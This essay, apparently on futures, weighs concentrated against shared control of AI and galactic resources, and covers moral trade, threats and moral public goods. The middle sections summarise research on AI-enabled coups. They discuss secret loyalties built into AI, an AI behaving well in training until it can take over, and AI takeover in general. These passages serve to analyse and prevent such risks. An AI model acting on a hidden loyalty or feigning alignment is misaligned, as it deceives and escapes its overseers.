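If the few people who control an AI take everyone else's property, what happens to the galaxies will depend on what those few want. On the simplest comparison, this is as good as dividing the galaxies among everyone. Most of us would expect it to turn out worse, but the case against concentrated control needs a further premise.

### A lottery against an equal split

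Suppose 1 person in 100 has good values and would put resources to the best possible use, while the other 99 would produce nothing of value with them. If a lottery makes one person dictator, there is a 1% chance of the best possible future and a 99% chance of a worthless one. If everyone gets an equal share instead, people with good values are certain to control 1% of the resources. If value is linear in resources and nobody trades, equal shares achieve 1% of the value of the best possible future, which is also the expected value of the lottery.

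The tie disappears if value isn't linear.

| How value depends on the share of resources in good hands | Dictator chosen by lot | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the share | 1% | 1% |
| Proportional to the square root of the share | 1% | 10% |
| The first 1% of resources achieves 90% of the value | 1% | 90% |
| Proportional to the square of the share | 1% | 0.01% |

In the third row, people with good values need very little, as Dan did once he had his first galaxy, and the split is 90 times as good as the lottery. The last row fits a goal that needs nearly everything at once, such as one work of art spanning all the galaxies, and someone with that goal should prefer the lottery. Someone who cares only about reaching a mostly-great future might also prefer it, because with linear value and no trade the lottery has a 1% chance of producing one and the split has none.

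Diminishing returns don't favour the split if they apply to harm as well. Suppose another 1 person in 100 wants to cause misery, and 1% of the resources is enough to get 90% of the way to the upper limit on good or to an equally large limit on bad. If we total good and bad separately, the split produces 90% of each, so its net value is zero, the same as the lottery's expected value. But under a split the other 99 people can stop the cruel one, which they couldn't do if the lottery made him dictator.

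### What could break the tie

People who seize power may have worse values than a ruler chosen by lottery. If only 1 in 500 of them has good values, rather than 1 in 100, the expected value falls from 1% to 0.2%. But if good futures are as narrow a target as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, a kind ruler with slightly mistaken values also loses nearly all the possible value. Selection for less kind rulers then matters only if it also makes the right values rarer, or if bad rulers create futures worse than empty ones.

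In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if only a few people have power, none of them may hold the right moral view. If each person has a 1 in 100 chance of having good values, a group of ten chosen at random has a 9.6% chance of including at least one such person. For a hundred people the chance is 63%, and for a thousand it is almost 100%. But the expected share of resources in good hands is 1% in every case, so a better chance of including such a person makes no difference by itself.

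The number of rulers matters if someone with a small share of power can achieve a lot, for example by trading with people who want different things. Suppose each ruler has a 1% chance of being good, and one good ruler among several could secure half of all possible value by bargaining. Control by ten people would then be worth about 5% of all possible value, and control by a thousand about 50%. Control by a single dictator would be worth 1%, because a bad dictator has no need to bargain with anybody. One advantage of sole control is that a dictator can't leave someone else to pay for a moral public good.

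Dictators can also make mistakes that nobody can reverse. Goldstein and Salib expect the power to correct errors to become more valuable in the far future, when policy will be more uncertain and rulers may live for a very long time. In a democracy, voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government, even if they don't know the best policy. The government's supporters accept the result because they may win next time.

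For example, a dictator might have a 50% chance of being wrong about whether digital minds can suffer, and never reconsider. A society might start with the same odds but review the question every generation, with a 10% chance each time of correcting a wrong answer. If reviews never overturn a right answer, the society's chance of being wrong falls to about 6% after twenty reviews. If each review also has a 5% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, the chance of being wrong settles at one in three. If new mistakes were as likely as corrections, it would stay at 50%, the same as the dictator's.

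### How a small group could take control

How bad the rulers would be depends partly on who is able to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They point out that even dictators currently rely on soldiers and civil servants. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, the dictator falls. An AI that surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove that check.

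A leader could take control by replacing the people he depends on with AIs that obey only him. A general whose soldiers are machines needn't worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties, which someone could build into an AI during its development. An army might buy and test such an AI without discovering the loyalty until the AI acted on it. A few officials could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at planning and persuasion to gain enough power to stage a coup.

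An AI-enabled coup could take several forms. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson discusses private groups that build their own armed forces and plotters who turn an existing army against the government. Elected leaders might instead use AI to dismantle the checks and balances on their power.

According to Forethought, the people most likely to plot to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. These people have already competed successfully for power, so the winner is unlikely to be typical of the population.

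To prevent such coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to check their systems for secret loyalties and to share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, explains that most powerful people have a selfish reason to support such measures, because a rival might otherwise seize power at their expense. Even so, 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

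Plotters might also lose control of their own coup. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

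Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and society can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely and reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson judged the AI models of early 2025 to be nicer, more patient and less selfish than people.

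However, the relevant comparison is between the people and the AIs that would seize power. Both are probably worse than average for their kind, and this difference from the average may matter more for AIs, because we know less about what future AIs will value.

AIs could have better values than people on average, and an AI takeover could still be worse than a human one, if AI values vary more and only those with bad values seize power. In a hypothetical example where higher scores mean better values, human scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so will average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

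Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the effect, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how willing they are to break the law and override other people, and less on what they ultimately want. Developers try to make AIs corrigible, meaning that they accept human control and correction, and also try to give them good values. An AI takeover would mean that the first effort had failed, but the second may have partly succeeded. If seizing power were unrelated to the scores, the AIs that took over would still average 1 and the people 0. If the same proportions of humans and AIs seized power as before, but the least cooperative did so instead of the lowest-scoring, the AIs that took over would have a higher average score than the people as long as the correlation between cooperativeness and score was below about 0.45.

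Seizing power may select strongly for people who are narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic, traits psychologists call the dark triad. Humans may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which developers would try not to encourage in an AI. Davidson adds that an AI capable of taking over would probably be too competent to make the worst mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from a rival, though a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. He also accepts that some people behave badly only because it helps them gain power, and might behave better once their position was secure.

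Davidson's optimism about AI depends on how companies train it. Much of future training may consist of tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing software. Such training would reward steady progress and efficient use of resources, and an AI driven mainly by those goals might fill much of the universe with something worthless. Davidson suggests training a programming AI inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and evaluators would sometimes check whether it was honest and kind.

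The most serious objection in online comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's values. A sufficiently capable AI would behave well whatever its goals were, because that earns reward and keeps it safe until it can take over. If so, we have no reason to rate AIs' values above people's on average.

Another commenter points out that AIs often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. In one experiment, a system trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. This shows that training can fail, but it isn't strong evidence that an AI's goals would be alien, since people understand what a ruler is.

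An AI takeover also seems more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as love or obedience, involves other people. One commenter doubts that this would protect us, because a dictator could replace his human companions with AIs that were funnier, more attractive and friendlier. But if he left some people alive, things might still improve later.

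Power-hungry people also rarely care much about what happens in other galaxies. A dictator might make life horrible around him and leave the rest of the universe to flourish. But one who wanted to live for as long as physics allows would have a reason to take all the energy he could reach. His preferences would be close to linear in resources, and he would leave nothing for anyone else.

Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to give an AI good values. If it is easy, an AI that takes over may still have many of them. If it is hard, the AI's values could be almost anything, while even a bad human ruler probably likes some of what other people like. Someone deciding whether to work on giving AI good values should compare a world where developers only just succeed with one where they only just fail. In the second world, the AI is more likely to have kept some human values than in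 a typical failure.

### What secure power would do to a ruler

A human ruler's values could also change after he took power. Optimists argue that secure power would improve most rulers. They say past rulers mistreated people mainly because they wanted land or labour, feared being overthrown, or believed false reports. A ruler with an obedient, superhuman AI would need nobody's labour and have no rivals to fear, and he could get a true answer to any question. Most people wish others more good than harm, and making everyone on Earth rich would cost him almost nothing. After centuries of safety and honest advice, he might become wiser and kinder.

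Pessimists expect terrible outcomes, because people have usually suffered most under rulers they couldn't hold to account. Leopold II had to work with a parliament as king of Belgium, but he ruled the Congo as his private possession, and his agents there killed and mutilated people to force them to collect rubber. The same man behaved very differently in the two places, which is good evidence that accountability matters, but it doesn't show that power changed his character. Optimists can add that he wanted the money from the rubber, and that machines could have collected the rubber instead.

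The settlement of North America is harder to reconcile with optimism. Settlers mostly wanted the land and had little need for the people who lived on it. A ruler with linear preferences, who values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, would want every star system the way settlers wanted land.

Optimists have a stronger case when they argue that AI could give rulers better information. In 1959, the Communist Party chief of the Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries to the Soviet state in one year. He reached the target largely by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled production afterwards. An honest AI could have warned Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that this would happen. But a ruler has to want honest answers, and he could have his AI trained to flatter him.

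Honest advice might not change what he values, either. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's essay, an argument that would convince someone after millions of years of reflection may not convince him before then. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

A long life doesn't guarantee that a ruler will eventually reconsider his values, either. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of beginning a serious moral inquiry and a 4% chance of permanently preventing one, for example by having his AI remove his doubts. Even if he lives forever, the chance that the inquiry comes first is only about one in five.

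Nobody has observed a ruler with unlimited and completely secure power, and laboratory experiments typically give people only a little power for a short time. Billionaires may be the closest comparison. They are safe and comfortable but give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn. A ruler who controlled many galaxies and was equally generous with them could make everyone now alive extremely rich and still waste most of the universe.

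Even a small chance of a sadistic ruler could outweigh the benefits of a kind one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the ruler is kind and the future is worth 40% of the best possible one, and a 5% chance that the ruler is sadistic and fills the universe with cruelty. If that cruelty is as bad as the best future is good, the expected value is 33% of the best future's value. If it is ten times as bad, the expected value is −12%.

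Optimists also argue that dividing control could be worse than having a single ruler. If AI can design weapons that nobody can defend against, everyone who controls such an AI is a danger to everyone else. If each controller has a 0.1% chance of using such a weapon, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% with ten controllers and 63% with a thousand. Preventing this might require so much surveillance that whoever ran it would have concentrated power anyway.

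Pessimists reply that defences improve along with weapons, and that spreading power has usually helped in the past. For example, India suffered repeated famines that killed millions under British rule, but has had none on that scale since independence. This example concerns political power, though, and having a vote doesn't enable someone to build a weapon. The distinction also limits the optimists' argument, because many people could share decisions about a few AIs without each controlling one.

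### A seizure by well-meaning people

The people who seize power might have good values. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that plans to end democracy and steer society indefinitely. In their example, the plan has a 20% chance of success, and success would achieve 50% of the value that is physically possible. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to achieve 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the seizure has an expected value of 10%, less than a quarter of the value of keeping markets and democracy.

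They use the example to question MacAskill's idea of viatopia, which he formally defines as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Only the seizure offers any chance of reaching that threshold, so someone who cared only about reaching it would choose the seizure. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which path is better on MacAskill's view, or whether the answer would change if the liberal path were certain to achieve only 15%. They judge paths by expected value, and the liberal path's is higher in both versions.

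The result depends heavily on how much the liberal path is worth. The seizure would need a 90% chance of success to match a liberal path worth 45%, a 30% chance to match one worth 15%, and only a 10% chance to match one worth 5%. The lowest of these values is plausible, since MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. His estimate covers every kind of surviving future, so it doesn't show that liberal institutions in particular would do so badly. But someone who expected them to achieve only 5% would need a different argument against the seizure.

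The liberal path isn't certain to succeed either. If it had a 40% chance of collapsing and achieving nothing, its expected value would fall from 45% to 27%. A failed seizure could also have negative value, because it might leave a tyrant in charge. If failures averaged −15%, the seizure's expected value would fall from 10% to −2%.

The 20% chance of success also has to account for several separate conditions. If the group has a 60% chance of having the right values, a 60% chance of then winning, and a 60% chance of keeping those values afterwards, its overall chance is about 22%. For the overall chance to reach 90%, each would have to be about 97%. The group would probably be very confident in its own values, but many groups that seized power in the past and ruled badly were also very confident in theirs.

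## Trade between owners with different values

People who are sure of their values can act on them by trading with the people who own what they need, rather than by seizing power. If the two sides care about different things, both may get more of what they want without either persuading the other.

### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord named and analysed such exchanges. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat for as long as she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul makes a small sacrifice that sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria, who used to give about $100, roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents.

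Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both think does good. Both can gain from this even if each thinks their own campaign spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then thinks the two original donations together would do as much good as $500 for their own side, so they both gain if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their own campaign.

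Moral trade in this sense better satisfies each side's moral view. Ord also counts mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat.

Organised moral trade is rare. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Republican donations with Democratic ones and send the matched money to charity. It closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law. People also tend to resist selling what they hold sacred, and an offer of money can make them less willing to compromise.

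Ord thinks the biggest practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Inspections and penalties can help with the first problem, but the second is much harder because Paul himself may not know what he would have done.

### Compromise between rivals for power

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) applies similar reasoning to groups competing to control the first AGI. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they are equally likely to win, each has an expected value of 50.

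They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some members of every species. If each side values this deal at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

The terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of victory, they would refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them. Economists often predict bargaining outcomes with John Nash's rule, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For one assumed range of possible deals, Tomasik calculates that the ecologists would get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain more from the deal but still end up with much less.

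Moral trade, like markets, therefore gives most weight to people who already have wealth or power. The animals in this example have neither and benefit only because the welfarists have some wealth or power to trade with.

### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way, and the second could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get almost everything it wants.

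Suppose the utilitarians start with 1% of each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the majority, which cares only about the Milky Way, owns the rest. Without trade, the utilitarians can achieve 1% of what they could achieve with everything. If they trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, the majority gets the whole Milky Way, and the utilitarians get all but one 20-billionth of what they wanted.

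The majority might demand a higher price. If its members sell separately and don't care about distant galaxies, competition between them should keep the price low. If they bargain as a group, they can hold out for more. The deal also fails if they object to what the utilitarians would build, for example because they want the universe left wild.

The majority may also charge far more for distant galaxies if the trade happens later. Once its members are rich enough to have satisfied the wants that fade as they are met, they may want more galaxies themselves.

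Several kinds of difference between owners make trade possible:

- One owner may want to live near Earth, while another is equally happy with resources anywhere.
- Two owners may need different materials. Tomasik contrasts a group that wants metal from planets with one that wants energy from stars.
- An impatient owner can give up what her stars will produce in a million years in return for more now.
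- Nobody may know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious owner can exchange a claim to it for a smaller but safer holding, and someone who minds risk less can take the gamble.
- Some goods satisfy two views at once. A hedonist might be able to make his society much freer at little cost in pleasure, and a neighbour who values freedom might be able to make hers much happier.

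AI agents that can search and negotiate with little effort would make deals between owners with different values easier, along with ordinary deals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could also make contracts impossible to break, which would remove much of the need for trust. But buyers and sellers often trade today because they expect different things to happen, and AI could remove that reason for trading.

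Contracts will be hardest to enforce over great distances. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. The most distant members would need 55 million years to send their representatives by radio and another 55 million to receive its decisions. If a galaxy broke the agreement and destroyed the inspectors, the others might never prove it.

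Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Each group could take its own region, or every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of projects, so that nobody would gain by sending more probes than their share. Either plan requires machines to keep their original goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very difficult. Both plans also assume that no controller is already too powerful to resist, since such a controller would not need to trade for territory.

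### When both sides want everything

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls moral trade the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. But he thinks it would work much less well if many groups developed linear preferences.

Lena values every galaxy equally. Another owner does too, but wants galaxies for a purpose she considers worthless. If neither cares when they get their galaxies, any trade that helps one harms the other, so both keep the shares they started with.

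Tossing a coin for all the galaxies doesn't help them either, though it would suit two people whose goals need nearly everything at once.

Owners with linear preferences can still gain from trade if they value resources differently. Suppose there are ten stars and ten planets. The first owner values each star at 9 points and each planet at 1, and the second values each star at 1 and each planet at 9. If each starts with five stars and five planets, each has 50 points out of a possible 100. If they trade until the first owner has all the stars and the second has all the planets, each has 90.

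Two owners who each start with half of the value they could possibly get can at most double it by trading. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same limit for goods that satisfy two views. Even if two owners find a kind of society that gives each of them 99.999% of the possible value, and build it in both their galaxies, each gets only about twice as much as before.

This limit depends on what each owner starts with. If the owner who prefers stars began with all the planets, she would have 10 points and could get nine times as much by swapping. An owner who starts with 1% of the possible value could in principle increase it a hundredfold, but the owner of the other 99% could gain only about 1%.

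With a hundred equal owners, each starts with 1% of the possible value by their own standard. All of them could gain nearly a hundredfold from a good that was nearly ideal by all hundred standards, but Forethought doubts that one would usually exist. A compromise that achieved only 5% of the possible value by every owner's standard would still give each of them five times as much as before. But if the best use of matter is far better than almost any other, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, even 5% may be unachievable.

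Owners with similar views can find it harder to trade than owners with different ones. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. A single act of worship can't satisfy both religions. Either Annie or Bob could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who would accept a temple anywhere she doesn't want to protect.

Trade would therefore help a small group with good values more if fewer other people wanted distant galaxies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this as an auction in which most buyers want places near home, so distant galaxies are cheap. Suppose everyone is equally rich, 1 owner in 10,000 has good values, and another 1 in 10,000 wants the same galaxies for something incompatible. The owners with good values would then get half of the distant galaxies, or 5,000 times their share of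 the wealth. If 1 owner in 10 were a rival, the owners with good values would get only about 0.1% of the distant galaxies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist, trade would then give altruists about 0.1% of the distant galaxies. If value is linear, this would make the future ten times better but still very far from mostly great.

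### Whether trade can enlarge the total

Goldstein and Salib object that this argument treats the total as fixed. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and the two could trade. Because the universe is expanding, more of it moves permanently out of reach every year, so faster spacecraft would leave both civilisations with more resources. New technology could also help them do more with what they have. Both could gain from this trade even if one were much more advanced and they shared no goals.

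Owners with linear preferences can still gain from trade. Suppose two civilisations would each reach 40 galaxies working separately, but 100 in total if they specialised. If they split the 100 equally, each gets 50, a gain of 25% by its own standard.

But each civilisation still has half the galaxies, so if only one of them has good values, the other half go to waste. If people with good values start with 1% of the resources, they also gain 25%, but 99% of the galaxies still go to other purposes. MacAskill's scale already measures futures against the best feasible one, which presumably includes the best feasible technology. Better spacecraft can bring a future closer to that standard, but they don't change what the other owners want.

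Specialisation can change the shares if one side gets more of the gains. If the propulsion experts take 15 of the 20 extra galaxies, they go from 40 to 55, while the others go from 40 to 45. The larger share goes to whoever has the scarcer skill or bargains harder. This helps good values only if the people who hold them are unusually productive or good at bargaining.

The gains from trade may also shrink as AI improves. If each civilisation could eventually make every discovery by itself, specialising would save only the resources that each would otherwise have lost or wasted in the meantime, though that could still be a large amount.

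### Threats

Bargaining can also destroy value. Suppose Alice and Bob each own 50 units of resources, and Bob cares about animals but Alice doesn't. She threatens to spend one of her units on tormenting animals unless he gives her 20 of his. Bob would consider the torment as bad as losing 30 units.

| What happens | Alice's units | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 50 | 50 |
| Bob pays | 70 | 30 |
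| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | 49 | 20 |

Bob ends up worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he pays. But he could turn down an ordinary offer and be no worse off.

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending her unit, so the threat works only if he believes she has committed herself to carrying it out. Unbreakable contracts would help people make honest deals, but the same technology could make threats believable. If Bob had committed himself just as firmly to never paying, the animals would suffer and both he and Alice would lose.

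Even a few such failures could ruin the future on some moral views. If owners spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and a unit of misery is as bad as a unit of happiness is good, 98% of the value remains. If a unit of misery is 100 times as bad, the future is slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider views that give much more weight to bad things than to good ones especially vulnerable to such failures. Views that limit how much value good things can add, and total the good and the bad separately, are vulnerable too. The least vulnerable views limit total value only after subtracting the bad from the good, and don't give the bad much extra weight.

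People with good values may also be easy to threaten. A woman who cares about suffering everywhere can be threatened in more ways than a man who cares only about his own monuments, and she may refuse to make threats herself. She could lose most of her resources by giving in to threats, even if nobody ever carried one out.

Having more value systems makes the problem of threats harder. Ten groups form 45 pairs in which one could threaten the other, and a hundred groups form 4,950. It also becomes more likely that at least one group is ruthless. In one version of its auction model, Forethought includes a few owners who would destroy everything, and makes what it calls a wild guess that between 1 person in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million would do this. In that version, adding owners stops helping at about 10,000. But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one owner could do so much damage, and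 its overall best guess is that the ideal number of owners is higher.

Preventing threats would require a rule against committing to harm others to extract concessions. To enforce it, someone would have to be able to inspect the AIs that might carry out the harm. The rule would also have to cover every owner with a capable AI, including those in distant galaxies. Other owners could refuse to let a probe leave the solar system until its owner had made verifiable commitments.

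The rule would also have to distinguish threats from offers. A man who enjoys meat can reasonably ask Victoria to pay him to stop eating it, but if he started eating it so that she would pay him to stop, his request is closer to extortion. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need to know whether he would have eaten meat if nobody had been willing to pay. Ord expects such behaviour to reduce the gains from moral trade but not to make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. But Alice can threaten Bob whether or not he has ever offered to pay anyone, so he can't protect himself by not making offers.

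MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that required large sacrifices, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would last. Alice stands to gain 20 units from her threat, so she has a reason to reject a ban on threats unless someone compensates her. Compensating her would reward her for being able to make the threat.

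## Shared moral goals that individual owners do not pay for

If two equal owners have linear preferences and want different things, trading can at most double what each has. A million owners can gain far more by cooperating if they all want the same thing a little. Suppose each owns one galaxy and can fill it with simulations of her own life or with a civilisation of happy strangers. Each gives 1,000 points to a galaxy of her own simulations, 1 point to any galaxy with a happy civilisation, and nothing to a galaxy of someone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations and get 1,000 points each. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million points.

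The example comes from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons and benefit from no matter who pays for it, such as the relief of distant poverty or an end to factory farming. Nobody can charge people for living in a world without factory farms the way a harbour can charge ships that use its lighthouse, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay.

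### How the idea developed

The economist Milton Friedman noticed this problem with private charity in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). The sight of poverty distressed him, and he would benefit equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Friedman thought neighbours in a small community could press each other to contribute, but that this was much harder in a large, impersonal society.

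Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, argued that redistribution could be a question of efficiency as well as fairness. Economists of the time usually kept the two separate. In the paper's example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. If Mutt would rather give Jeff a dollar than keep it, the gift makes both of them better off, so the original division wasn't Pareto efficient. Critics of the market's wealth-based weights compare how much a dollar matters to different people, but this argument doesn't need that comparison. Mutt would probably hand over the money voluntarily if there were only two people, but among millions, each Mutt can wait for the others to give. Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation is the reason governments exist.

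They also worked out what taxes such people would choose. Suppose five people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and each wants to give everyone poorer 5% of the difference between their incomes. The person earning $2,000 pays $50, which is 2.5% of her income, and the person earning $5,000 pays $500, or 10%. Taxpayers' own wishes can therefore lead to a progressive tax. But the calculation assumes that everyone has the same tastes, that taxes don't discourage work, and that politics accurately reflects people's wishes.

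Real budgets fit the theory only partly. Estimates that Hochman and Rodgers examined show that, after all taxes and public spending in 1960, American families with incomes below $2,000 gained about $441 each, while those with incomes between $2,000 and $3,000 gained about $1,110. Taxpayers who wanted to help the poor would presumably have given the poorest families the most. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems* (Kuehn 2022), the economist James Buchanan, an early supporter of the theory, at first made an even broader argument for redistribution than his colleagues Hochman and Rodgers, but had largely rejected that argument by the mid-1970s.

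The theory needs very little altruism to work on paper. In *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, Waldmann (2007) considers people who give a stranger's welfare 0.00001 of the weight they give their own. Suppose a rich woman is one of them, and a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to a poor person as to a rich one. Giving a dollar to a poor person is worth only a tenth of a cent to her, so she keeps it. But if a tax takes a dollar from each of ten million rich people and gives it to the poor, she values the result at about $9,900, after subtracting the other taxpayers' losses.

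### Nobles and peasants

In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together, so he gives each peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight he gives his own.

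Suppose a peasant's income is 1. An extra unit of income is worth 1 to a peasant and 1/10,000 to a noble. But the noble gives a peasant's welfare only a millionth of the weight he gives his own, so keeping the unit is worth a hundred times more to him than giving it away. Now suppose a tax takes one unit from each of a thousand nobles and gives it to the peasants. Each noble loses 1/10,000, but he values the peasants' thousand-unit gain at 1/1,000. The tax is worth ten times what he loses, although he would never have given the money voluntarily.

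The advantage shrinks as the tax rises, because the nobles become poorer and the peasants richer. In the table, a noble's utility is the log of his own income plus the average log of the peasants' incomes.

| Tax on nobles | Each noble's income | Each peasant's income | Each noble's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 10.32 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 9.21 |

Christiano writes that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax to none, but would roughly break even at that rate. A wiki note by IssaRice, *Moral public goods example*, therefore sets up the calculation to find the highest tax a noble would accept. The nobles most prefer a 45% tax because it leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano thinks the argument supports redistributing something like 50% of income, rather than 99%, and accepts that people who care about nobody else would lose from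 it.

Friedman's son David had argued that if almost everyone wants a hungry man to eat, someone kind will feed him without any politician's help. A reader of Christiano's post defended part of this view, suggesting that Christiano had chosen nobles who were just kind enough to support a tax but not quite kind enough to give. In the kingdom, a noble will support some tax if he gives a peasant more than a ten-millionth of the weight he gives himself, and will give voluntarily if the weight is more than a ten-thousandth. The threshold for giving is a thousand times higher because there are a thousand nobles. Christiano replied that a modern country has so many more taxpayers that the ratio is over a million, so a great many people could care enough to support a tax but not enough to give.

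Another reader showed that the result depends on how many rich people there are. Taking one unit of income from every noble gives each peasant a thousandth of a unit. If a unit is worth only a hundred times as much to a peasant as to a noble, the nobles would value that gain at a tenth of what they lost, and would oppose the tax. Christiano responded with an example of a billion rich people and a billion poor people, with money again worth a hundred times as much to the poor. Taking a dollar from every rich person then gives every poor person a dollar, and each rich person values this at $20 even if he cares five times as much about himself as about all the poor together. So the argument is weaker if automation leaves only a few people rich.

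Foreign aid is harder for Christiano to explain. One reader asked why governments had put so much less effort into binding agreements on aid than into agreements on pollution or weapons, if relieving poverty is a public good like any other. Rich countries had agreed on a target of 0.7% of national income, but nobody enforced it. Small countries such as Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden were among those giving the largest shares, at around 0.9%. Christiano's argument implies that large countries should give larger shares, because their taxes bind more people. The reader suspected that many people help the poor partly to look virtuous. Christiano agreed that Americans evidently don't want to spend much on aid, but thought international agreements were generally too weak for the lack of one on aid to prove much.

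### Ten billion owners

Forethought applies the same reasoning to a future in which people decide what to do with distant galaxies. In its model, everyone has the utility function

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Here *x* is what a person spends on basic consumption, and *y* is what she spends on a private project that nobody else values, such as simulations of herself. Everyone's total spending on a shared good is *g*. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and there are 10 billion people.

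An extra dollar of basic consumption is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls as *x* rises. An extra dollar for the private project is always worth 0.025, and one for the shared good is always worth 5 × 10⁻¹², or one five-billionth as much.

A dictator who owns everything buys basics until another dollar of them is worth no more to him than a dollar spent on his private project. This happens when 1/(2√*x*) = 0.025, so *x* is $400. He spends the remaining $100 trillion or so on his project and nothing on the shared good.

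If everyone has an equal share and acts alone, each person has $10,000 and, reasoning in the same way, spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on a private project. In total, $4 trillion goes to basics and $96 trillion to 10 billion separate projects. Each person's utility is 20 + 0.025 × 9,600, or 260.

Now suppose they can agree that each person's dollar goes to the shared good only if everyone else's does too. Giving up a dollar then adds $10 billion to the shared good, which raises each person's utility by 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05. That is twice what a dollar adds in a private project, so nobody funds private projects. People buy basics only until another dollar of basics adds just 0.05, so 1/(2√*x*) = 0.05 and *x* = $100. Basics take $1 trillion and the shared good gets $99 trillion. Each person's utility is now 10 + 495, or 505, nearly double what it was before.

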